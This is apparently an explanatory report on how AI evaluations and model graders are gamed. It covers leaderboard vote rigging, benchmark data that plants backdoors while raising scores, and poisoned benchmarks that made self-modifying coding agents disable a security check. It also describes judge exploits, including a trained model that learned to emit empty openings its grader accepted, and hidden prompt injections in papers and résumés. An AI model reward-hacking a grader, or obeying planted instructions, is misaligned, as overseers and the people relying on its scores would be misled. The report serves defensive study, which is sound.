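Developers must follow Arena's rules on variants, but anyone can vote. In January 2025, two groups of researchers studied how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Both ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes and did not alter the real leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who can tell with 95% accuracy whether the target model wrote an answer. The attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise doesn't vote.

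| Starting place | Place reached | Dishonest votes | Interactions with the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The attacker needs so many interactions because they can't choose which models appear. With 129 models and two in each contest, a given model appears about once in every 65 contests, so 3,127 useful votes take roughly 200,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions. Lifting the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

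*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Because the program estimates all the ratings together, a vote between two other models can also slightly change the target model's position. An attacker who exploited this could improve a model's ranking with hundreds of new votes. In one example, a model rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place under normal voting. Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, so their vote totals should be compared with Huang and colleagues' tens of thousands of interactions, not with Huang and colleagues' hundreds of votes.

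The number of interactions matters because a site can limit and monitor them. At 50 prompts per account per day, submitting 206,000 prompts would take 100 accounts about 41 days. Huang and colleagues estimated that without any defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Arena already had some defences, including protection against automated traffic, limits on voting and a search for suspicious users. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its staff on further measures. By May 2025, according to LMArena's policy, the site also ran an automated bot check on every chat and vote, gave very common prompts less weight, and delayed new rankings so that staff could deal with problems by hand. It was planning to add optional logins.

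Huang and colleagues also tested a statistical check that compares each user's votes with the preferences of ordinary users. It easily caught attackers who voted at random in contests that didn't involve the target, but those who followed the public ranking in these contests went undetected. Publishing slightly inaccurate ratings made them detectable, but it also made the ranking less useful to everyone else. The researchers concluded that defences could make an attack much more expensive but could not rule one out, since a rich attacker could hire many people to vote.

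In a note included in that paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. No attempt seems to have been publicly confirmed since. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attacker would have tried to look like ordinary voters, and outsiders can't see the account and network data that might expose the attack.

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes later research that also shows how few votes can matter. Researchers at MIT and IBM searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones, and removing just two changed which model came first. This isn't evidence of rigging. The researchers chose the two votes knowing all the others, and a first place that depends on two votes is practically a tie. On MT-bench, another ranking, they had to remove 2.74% of the ratings to change the leader.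 They advise sites to screen for unusual votes so that a few mistakes don't decide which model comes first.

### What the company can ask about the supplier's first place

The publishing company can check most of what matters in a few minutes: the supplier's rank spread, whether the score is still preliminary, and whether the name and settings on the leaderboard match the version in the contract. It can also ask how many variants the supplier tested before release, but the supplier doesn't have to answer, and Arena's rules give the company no way to find out for itself.

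The company should also consider who is voting, and on what. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers. A sample of 33,000 conversations from the site contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. When they studied the site, it also rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which would exclude many long articles. Visitors vote for the answer they would rather read, whereas the company needs a number between 0 and 1 that correctly separates spam from genuine work.

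## Deciding whether to train on benchmark data

Developers use benchmarks both to compare finished models and to choose training data. If a model scores higher after training on a dataset, its developer has a reason to keep that dataset. Someone who supplies a benchmark, or training data that raises scores on one, can therefore influence what models learn.

### Why developers adopt data that raises scores

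In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how the Allen Institute for AI, which made Dolma 3, chooses training data. They selected 100 billion tokens of text for a training stage between pretraining and post-training. To test a dataset for this stage, they typically trained a model briefly on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They then compared that model's benchmark scores with those of a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 short runs and kept the best five. Some of the data they kept consisted of new problems modelled on the 7,500 training examples of the MATH benchmark. Training on these problems raised the MATH score by 13.2 points.

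*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automatic version of this process. The method ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark training examples and by default keeps the top tenth of the text. Models trained on the selected pages needed about half as much computation to reach the same accuracy as models trained on a leading open dataset. With this method, a benchmark's author affects which web pages a model learns from, even if no benchmark question enters the training data.

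Developers also buy tasks that work much like benchmarks, each with an automatic grader. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in this trade in early 2026 for an Epoch AI newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Buyers can use the same task for training or testing, though training is far more common. Their main worry about quality was that models would earn high scores without doing the work. Checking for this is useful but doesn't show what else a model might learn from the tasks.

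### Poisoned data that also raises the score

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, published in October 2026, Yixin Wu, Rachel Hong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this incentive. An ordinary backdoor only has to leave a model's scores unchanged. Theirs had to meet two conditions:

score after training − score before training > 0

and a high attack success rate on triggered inputs that the developer had never seen. The higher score gives the developer a reason to adopt the data, and the backdoor is what the attacker gains from it.

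They defined five scenarios by what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. They tested each on three tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, making 30 configurations.

| What the attacker controls | What the developer does | Gain in benchmark score, in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trains on it and tests on an honest benchmark | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
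| Test data | Trains on the test questions | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test data | Trains on reworded test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test data | Trains on reworded test questions after removing near-copies of the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
| Training and test data | Trains on one and tests on the other | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, the planted behaviour was choosing the first option whatever the right answer, and the poisoned share was 5%. For judging the sentiment of tweets, it was calling any text about AI negative, with a poisoned share of 10%. For answering requests that sound risky but are harmless, it was refusing those that asked for help with preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use, with a poisoned share of 2%. Wu and colleagues measured attack success on 300 or 500 inputs per task and mention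 no repeated tries, so the success rates are presumably for one answer per input.

The score gains have different causes. When the attacker controlled only the training data, the gains came from the useful examples in it, and adding more poison reduced them. For two of the tasks, the baseline model had received no further training, so training on almost any relevant dataset might have raised the score. When the developer trained on test questions, most of the gain came from ordinary contamination. When the attacker controlled both the training and test data, a shared clue in the wording helped the model score well, but that advantage would disappear on anyone else's test.

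A poisoned training set is therefore the most worrying case for a careful developer. The developer could keep training separate from testing, use a reliable benchmark, see a real improvement and still adopt a model that contains a backdoor.

Removing near-copies of test questions did little against the attack because that check detects shared wording, not wrong answers. Rewording removed nearly all triggers made of rare strings or invisible characters, but left in place more than 99% of those based on a topic or on the format of the answer options.

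Wu and colleagues also tried a filter that flags inputs a small language model finds hard to predict. At a false positive rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. The poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones. In those two tasks, a filter that flagged unusually predictable inputs would have ranked a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time. But a developer wouldn't know beforehand whether to flag predictable or unpredictable inputs, and another attacker's examples might be harder to predict than clean ones.

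### Coding agents that modify themselves

A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described one that secretly added a flaw to other programs and to new copies of itself. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, investigated whether a poisoned benchmark could have a similar effect on coding agents that modify themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of tasks, studies its failures, and edits its own instructions or tools to score better next time. Its language model stays the same, so scanning the model's weights for a backdoor would find nothing.

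They gave three published agents a benchmark that rewarded turning off a security check on web connections. After several rounds of self-modification, each agent solved ten ordinary programming tasks three times. These tasks gave no reason to turn the check off. As a control, they ran some of the same agents on a matching benchmark that secure code could pass. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each run.

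| Agent | Language model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not tested |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
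| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The controls show that the poisoned benchmark caused the insecure code. The effect also appeared in larger programs where the web connection was a minor detail. The contaminated agents wrote insecure code in at least 10 of 15 solutions to these tasks, and the original agents did so in none.

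The attack was less dependable than it looks from the table. The original Darwin Gödel Machine was instructed to make general improvements instead of ones suited to particular tasks, and it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno had to change those instructions, which a real attacker who controlled only the benchmark couldn't do. Also, only one of the five kinds of security flaw they first tried worked well. Using what they had learned, they later found two more that worked in part. With one of these, the three agents wrote insecure code in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions.

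Once an agent was contaminated, further self-modification on clean tasks rarely helped. After more rounds on the clean benchmark, the three agents still wrote insecure code in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 solutions. With a general security benchmark that included an added relevant task, the counts were 27, 30 and 30. A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw reduced them to 8, 0 and 0, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. A developer would need to know about the flaw already to write that benchmark.

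### How likely this is in practice

Wu and colleagues studied small models, but size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that 200 poisoned examples, or 5% of the training data, planted a backdoor that almost always worked in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succumbed in two of the three self-modifying agents, was among the leading models of late 2025.

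A supplier who writes the whole dataset could realistically poison 2% to 10% of it, though those shares would be very high for web text. These shares amounted to between 266 and 1,000 poisoned examples. In the tweet task, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 gave a success rate of at least 99% when the attacker supplied the training set. When the developer built the training set from poisoned test questions, even 200 poisoned examples gave a success rate below 8%. In the preference-training runs described earlier, the success rates were 30% and 7%.

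A person reading the data might well have noticed the attack, because many of the poisoned answers were plainly wrong. If 5% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples will include at least one poisoned example more than 99% of the time. If 1% is poisoned, it will include none about 37% of the time. The reader also has to recognise the poisoned examples, and a few wrong answers can look like ordinary labelling mistakes. Unnecessary refusals are harder to spot because they may look like caution. Neither study tested human reviewers.

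No real attack of this kind is publicly known. Wu and colleagues used the higher score as a stand-in for a developer's willingness to adopt the data, and they acknowledge that cost and the supplier's reputation also matter. They ran each configuration only once. Roesner and Kohno knew of nobody using the three agents to write software for real customers. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but they don't estimate how often developers will encounter it.

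### Choosing whether to use the data

A developer should keep test questions, including reworded ones, out of training. This would prevent the three scenarios in which the attacker poisons only the test data. Keeping them out takes deliberate effort because public datasets often contain benchmark questions. When Ettinger and colleagues checked their candidate data, they found complete test or validation sets inside existing collections. Removing this material lowered some scores considerably and left others unchanged. The model did better on GSM8K after the removal, even though that benchmark had leaked in full.

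Clean test data and a higher score don't make a training set safe. In *Malice in Agentland*, further training on 200 clean tasks raised a poisoned agent's success at ordinary work by about 10 percentage points but left the backdoor's success rate practically unchanged. The training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, which the planted behaviour didn't prevent.

The developer therefore needs to compare the model before and after adopting the data, using inputs that the supplier didn't choose. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for self-modifying agents, with no attacker involved. The modified agents completed 47.2% of tasks, up from 35.7% for unmodified copies, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests that the copies passed. The safety result exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the modified agents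 would fail. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the modified agents failed 32% and the copies failed 24%. A developer who measured only completed tasks would miss even this smaller difference.

Suppose someone offers the publishing company a public set of labelled submissions that raises its model's score on a spam benchmark. The company can train two copies of its model from the same starting point, one with the new data and one with an equal amount of data it already trusts, then test both on 1,000 recent submissions that its editors have labelled. If the copy trained on the new data does no better on those submissions, the company has no reason to take the data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends evaluating agents on separate tasks to distinguish real improvements from overfitting to a benchmark.

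If the improvement does appear, the editors should read the submissions on which the two copies disagree and group them by subject. Suppose a backdoor makes the new model misjudge all 20 submissions about one company. That lowers its accuracy by at most 2 points, so a 5-point improvement elsewhere would still leave it more accurate overall. Grouping the submissions by subject would make the 20 errors obvious.

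Software can help find differences the editors didn't think to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two automated methods that describe how two models' answers differ. Both detected that one fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, but neither detected that another had learned to assume its user was a woman. Other methods compare the models' internal signals or the probabilities they give to words. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one method that uses internal signals works less well when the training data also includes unrelated material, as real training sets usually do.

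All of these comparisons could still miss a rare trigger. If it occurs in one submission in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The company has to weigh that risk against the size of the improvement, and a gain of 2 points from an unknown supplier may not justify it.

Sometimes a developer can get a similar improvement without using the supplier's data. Ettinger and colleagues found a public set of rewritten mathematical web pages useful but did not like its licence, so they used a different model to apply the same rewriting instructions to the original pages. In short test runs, the published set raised the MATH score by 16.0 points and their version raised it by 18.5. They still had to trust the original pages and the model that rewrote them, but they no longer depended on the supplier's finished examples.

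## Using a language model to grade, review or screen

Suppose the publishing company also has a general-purpose language model score each non-spam article from 1 to 10, then sends the editors only the best. Developers already use models this way to grade benchmark answers, many researchers use them when reviewing papers, and employers use them to sort job applications. In every case, the person who wants a high score writes most of what the model reads.

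### How a model gives a score

The company would write a prompt containing its instructions, its criteria and the text of the submission. In other set-ups, the model picks the better of two answers, or compares an answer with a reference answer and replies yes or no. Software joins these parts into one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where the submission begins and ends, but only the model's training leads it to treat the text between them as material to assess. If a sentence in the submission reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in a document that someone else gives to the model.

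A submission can also get a higher score without containing instructions to the model. In the text that models learn from, a confident tone or a famous institution often accompanies good work, so a model may give a submission a higher score for these features even when the work is poor.

### Answers with nothing in them

Model graders can fail as badly as the program graders described earlier. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. One benchmark they attacked was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compared each entry's answers to 805 instructions with another model's. Constant answers that only argued for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. One that imitated the layout of the grading form confused the grader about what it was comparing and had a win rate of 76.8%. An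 automated search for a better version raised this to 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. The attackers could query the grader but didn't use the test questions.

These win rates include a correction meant to stop long answers from winning by length alone. The correction raised the cheat's win rate because the cheat was short. Without the correction, the final version had a win rate of 76.9%.

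The next year, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler weakness by accident. They were using one model to grade another during training, and the model being trained began to write only a few opening words, which the grader marked as correct. They then tested ten such responses, each just punctuation, a blank space or a stock opening, on five sets of questions with reference answers.

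| Grader | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to the training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

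Zhao and colleagues present the last row as their solution. They added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. But most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples, which alone cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra training did not make the grader noticeably worse at judging real answers.

Other defences were less reliable. Giving the grader only the two answers, without the question, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the larger Qwen model's overall rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

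Mistakes like these do more damage in training than in testing, because a model learns to repeat whatever the grader rewards. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that a hardened grader cut the number of wrong answers accepted during a mathematics training run from an average of 655 to 42.

Using several models as graders also makes attacks less likely to succeed. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searches for effective text succeeded against 39.4% of decisions by committees of three models and 19.3% by committees of seven. Attacks built for one open model worked on another more than half the time, which may be why adding models didn't lower the success rate further.

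### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were using white text or tiny print to hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review. Most of the instructions asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. The instructions in three papers also listed which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

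Lin found none on four other preprint sites and none in published papers. The true number was probably higher, since authors could have removed the text before posting a paper publicly. The search shows that authors tried this, but not that it got any paper accepted.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because an author setting a trap doesn't need to request praise and could request something harmless and conspicuous instead. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

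Such instructions have since turned up in published papers too, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted one such paper, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The paper's authors confirmed that they had inserted the text, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

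Whether a hidden instruction works depends mostly on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without one hidden request for a positive review. They counted how many of the papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 reached at least 8 with the request added.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
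|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low rates are encouraging but apply to only one request in one position. The results changed a great deal when Li and colleagues varied the wording and position for Gemini 3 Flash. They tested no defences, and stronger models have come out since.

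Gemini 3 Flash would have screened papers poorly even without an attack. It gave only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers a score below 8, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of them. So nearly half of the rejected papers, if not more, scored 8 or higher.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 gave a higher score to between 7% and 13% of the low-scoring papers after the request was added, but models don't always give the same paper the same score. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave the same score ten times in a row to only 56.5% of papers.

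Showing the model images of the pages may help it detect hidden text, which appears in the extracted text but not in the images. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests this as one reason its review system sometimes detected hidden text, though such text strongly influenced every system it tested.

### How conferences responded

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, said in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025) that hidden requests for a good review are misconduct. The conference had banned reviewers from using language models, but it said the ban did not excuse these requests, just as a ban on reviewers taking bribes does not excuse an author who offers one. It allowed hidden prompts meant to detect AI use. ICLR's 2026 rules also class hidden instructions to models as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use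 of a language model and holds them responsible for what the model writes.

In 2026, ICML's *LLM Policy* set up two tracks for reviewers, one that banned language models and one that allowed limited help. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers put hidden instructions for language models in the papers they sent out. According to *AI's latest casualty*, they detected 506 reviewers on the no-AI track who had used a model, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. Of the reviewers caught, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

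This is also the best evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory, because hundreds of reviewers submitted text from a chatbot that had followed one. However, getting a chatbot to leave a harmless mark is easier than getting it to change a verdict, and nobody knows how often chatbots failed to follow the instruction.

NeurIPS used hidden prompts in 2026 too. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, one researcher called them a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers, while Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, defended them as workable.

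### Higher scores without a hidden instruction

Even if hidden text is banned, an author can still rewrite the visible text for the model. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version of this attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. It raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4-mini. Hidden requests had not raised any low-scoring paper to 8 with GPT-5.4-mini, so rewording can work even on a model that doesn't follow hidden commands.

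*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) also raised papers' scores by changing their presentation but not their science. Changing how the reviewer understood a paper worked much better than superficial polishing, and attempts to answer particular criticisms often backfired.

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which signs of quality affect the score a language model gives a paper. They gave Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 different versions of 100 ICLR 2025 papers, a quarter of which had been rejected, and measured the average change in score on a ten-point scale.

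| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the paper came from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Told that it came from a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident rebuttal with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

The rebuttal raised the scores of 81% of papers and lowered none. Wang and colleagues measured the change from the first score, so part of the rise may come from asking the model to reconsider. The remarks about institutions went into the model's instructions, which an author can't edit, so they show a bias more than a way to attack the model.

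Wang and colleagues conclude that the models score cautious versions lower than the originals and bold versions almost the same. The finding about bold versions is roughly true of Gemini 2.5, but GPT 5.1 marked them down nearly as much as cautious ones. Making every claim bolder would have lowered an author's score with both models.

### Job applications

For years, the only evidence that applicants hid white text in their résumés was anecdotal. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for prompt injections and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that now uses the researchers' detectors.

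Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, but no instruction to the model. Only about 140 contained an instruction, or one in 1,400 of all résumés, based on the reported shares. Hidden keywords predate language models and appeared in 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool simple keyword searches. The share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

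Zhang and colleagues' checks don't support their claim that 1% is a conservative lower bound. The detector used for the count flagged 793 of 62,029 résumés, and they estimate that 683 of those were real cases. A second detector found 41 more, bringing the total to 724. They also read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 1% or 2%.

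Their study measured how often applicants hide text, but the evidence on whether hiding text has ever got anyone a job is only anecdotal. Laboratory tests show that hidden text could affect a screening model. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models, and some attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. For several of the models, a warning in the prompt lowered the average success rate by only about 2 to 12 percentage points.

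### When everyone can respond to the rule

Hidden text breaks the rules, but much of what people do to get a better grade is allowed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can then improve their child's chances by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

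The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A Contestant whose true features are x can present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that gives the largest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (1) is a gain of 2, so the Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and the amount subtracted for making it is less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what each person deserved before any changes.

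For example, suppose a test has a pass mark of 600, and people who would score at least 600 without gaming deserve to pass. For each applicant, the benefit of passing equals the effort of gaining 40 points by gaming. Everyone who starts at 560 or above can then pass, though someone at exactly 560 gains nothing overall. If the examiners expect this and raise the mark to 640, only people who start at 600 or above can reach it without the effort outweighing the benefit.

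| Score without gaming | Deserves to pass? | Result with a mark of 600 | Result with a mark of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 580 | No | Pays 20 and passes | Fails |
| 610 | Yes | Passes at no cost | Pays 30 and passes |
| 650 | Yes | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |

The higher mark selects the right people again, but honest applicants between 600 and 640 now have to raise their scores to get a pass they already deserved. The method also depends on everyone facing the same cost per point. If each point costs one applicant 0.5, perhaps because of a good tutor, that person can go from 570 to 640 for 35. Someone who starts at 610 and pays 2 per point would have to spend 60, so a deserving applicant fails and an undeserving one passes.

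Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, finding such a rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve.

They also tried their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. Removing a link to malware, for example, costs a spammer money. A classifier that accounted for such costs was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong. The publishing company could give more weight to features that a spammer can't afford to change.

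With a language model, some of these attacks take very little time or money. Gal's attack took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper, so nearly every author could afford it. Because it worked only some of the time, passing would depend partly on luck if the pass mark were raised.

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, what a person deserves is fixed, so studying for the test would count as gaming. In practice, the company has to separate real improvements, which make the article better for readers, from gaming, which only raises the score. Adding a source that supports a claim is an improvement, and hiding a list of keywords is gaming. A rewritten abstract could be either, and Gal notes that the attack is hard to tell from ordinary editing.

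### Checks on a model's scores

The company can first look for text that people can't see. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes hidden prompts as a mismatch between the displayed page and the text that software extracts. Lin recommends turning each page into an image, reading the text back from the image, and comparing it with the extracted text. Differences can have innocent causes, such as leftover pieces of a template, so someone should check them before accusing the author.

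General-purpose prompt-injection detectors work poorly on résumés. On the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied, two detectors found only 5% and 7% of the known cases, because hidden keywords look like ordinary résumé text. A third detector found 87%, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged were harmless.

The next check is to score the submission with and without the suspicious text. *ResumeShield* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed. Because scores vary between runs, the company should score each version several times. If a score typically varies by 0.5 points, the difference between two single scores varies by about 0.7, enough to hide a half-point shift. Averaging ten scores of each version reduces that variation to about 0.2. *ResumeShield* also recommends keeping applicants' text separate from the model's instructions.

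This comparison can't catch persuasive wording in the visible text, so editors should also score a random sample without seeing the model's scores. Suppose 30 of 3,000 submissions contain an attempt to game the model, and 20 of those are among the model's 300 highest-ranked. A random sample of 200 from all 3,000 would miss all 30 about one time in eight. A random sample of 50 from the top 300 would include at least one about 98% of the time. The company needs both samples, since only the one drawn from all submissions can show whether the model is rejecting good work.

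The model's score should be advisory, and an editor should make every decision. Gal warns that an inflated AI review could sway the people who read it, so editors should form an opinion before they see the score. The AAAI conference went further for its 2026 meeting by giving every paper an AI review with no score, alongside the human reviews.

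## Using a detector against people who want to get past it

Unlike a model that grades articles, the company's spam screener only flags a submission or lets it through. Its detection rate is the share of spam that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine submissions that it flags. To work out how likely a flagged submission is to be spam, the editors need both of these rates and the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that are spam.

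### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are spam. A screener with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 pieces of spam and 99 of the 9,900 genuine submissions. Only 90 of its 189 alarms, or about 48%, are right. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

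bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose spammers then learn to disguise their submissions, and the detection rate falls to 30%. Genuine writers haven't changed how they write, so the number of false alarms stays the same, and only 30 of 129 alarms, or about 23%, are correct.

| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Spam flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Genuine submissions flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 48% | 23% |
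| Spam that reaches the editors | 10 | 70 |
| Accuracy over all submissions | 98.9% | 98.3% |

Accuracy hardly changes, although seven times as much spam gets through. A screener that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 99%.

Network security has the same problem. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used 3.5 million traffic records in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, and 97.47% of the records were harmless. A program that always answers "harmless" is therefore 97.47% accurate on them. They trained three ordinary classifiers, and the only neural network among them learned to do that. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, a false positive rate of 1% also means 10,000 false alarms a day.

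A supplier can make a detector look better by testing it on data with an unrealistic base rate. If half the test items were spam, 99% of the same screener's alarms would be right.

### Why accuracy on ordinary data can mislead

A standard test weights each kind of item by how common it was in the collected data, but an attacker can make a rare kind common. Suppose 4% of the company's old spam was disguised as book reviews, and the screener misses half of that and catches everything else. Its detection rate in the test is 98%. Once spammers discover the weakness and disguise all their spam as book reviews, the same screener catches only 50%.

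Many early spam filters added up a weight for each word, so spammers could get past them by adding words typical of legitimate mail to cancel out the words typical of spam. The filters remained just as accurate on ordinary mail, because nobody had altered it.

Malware authors have less freedom, since an altered program must still run. A laboratory attack that changes only the numbers a detector calculates from a file may produce numbers that no working program would have. But a failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because a better-suited attack may succeed, as one did against the PDF detectors described earlier.

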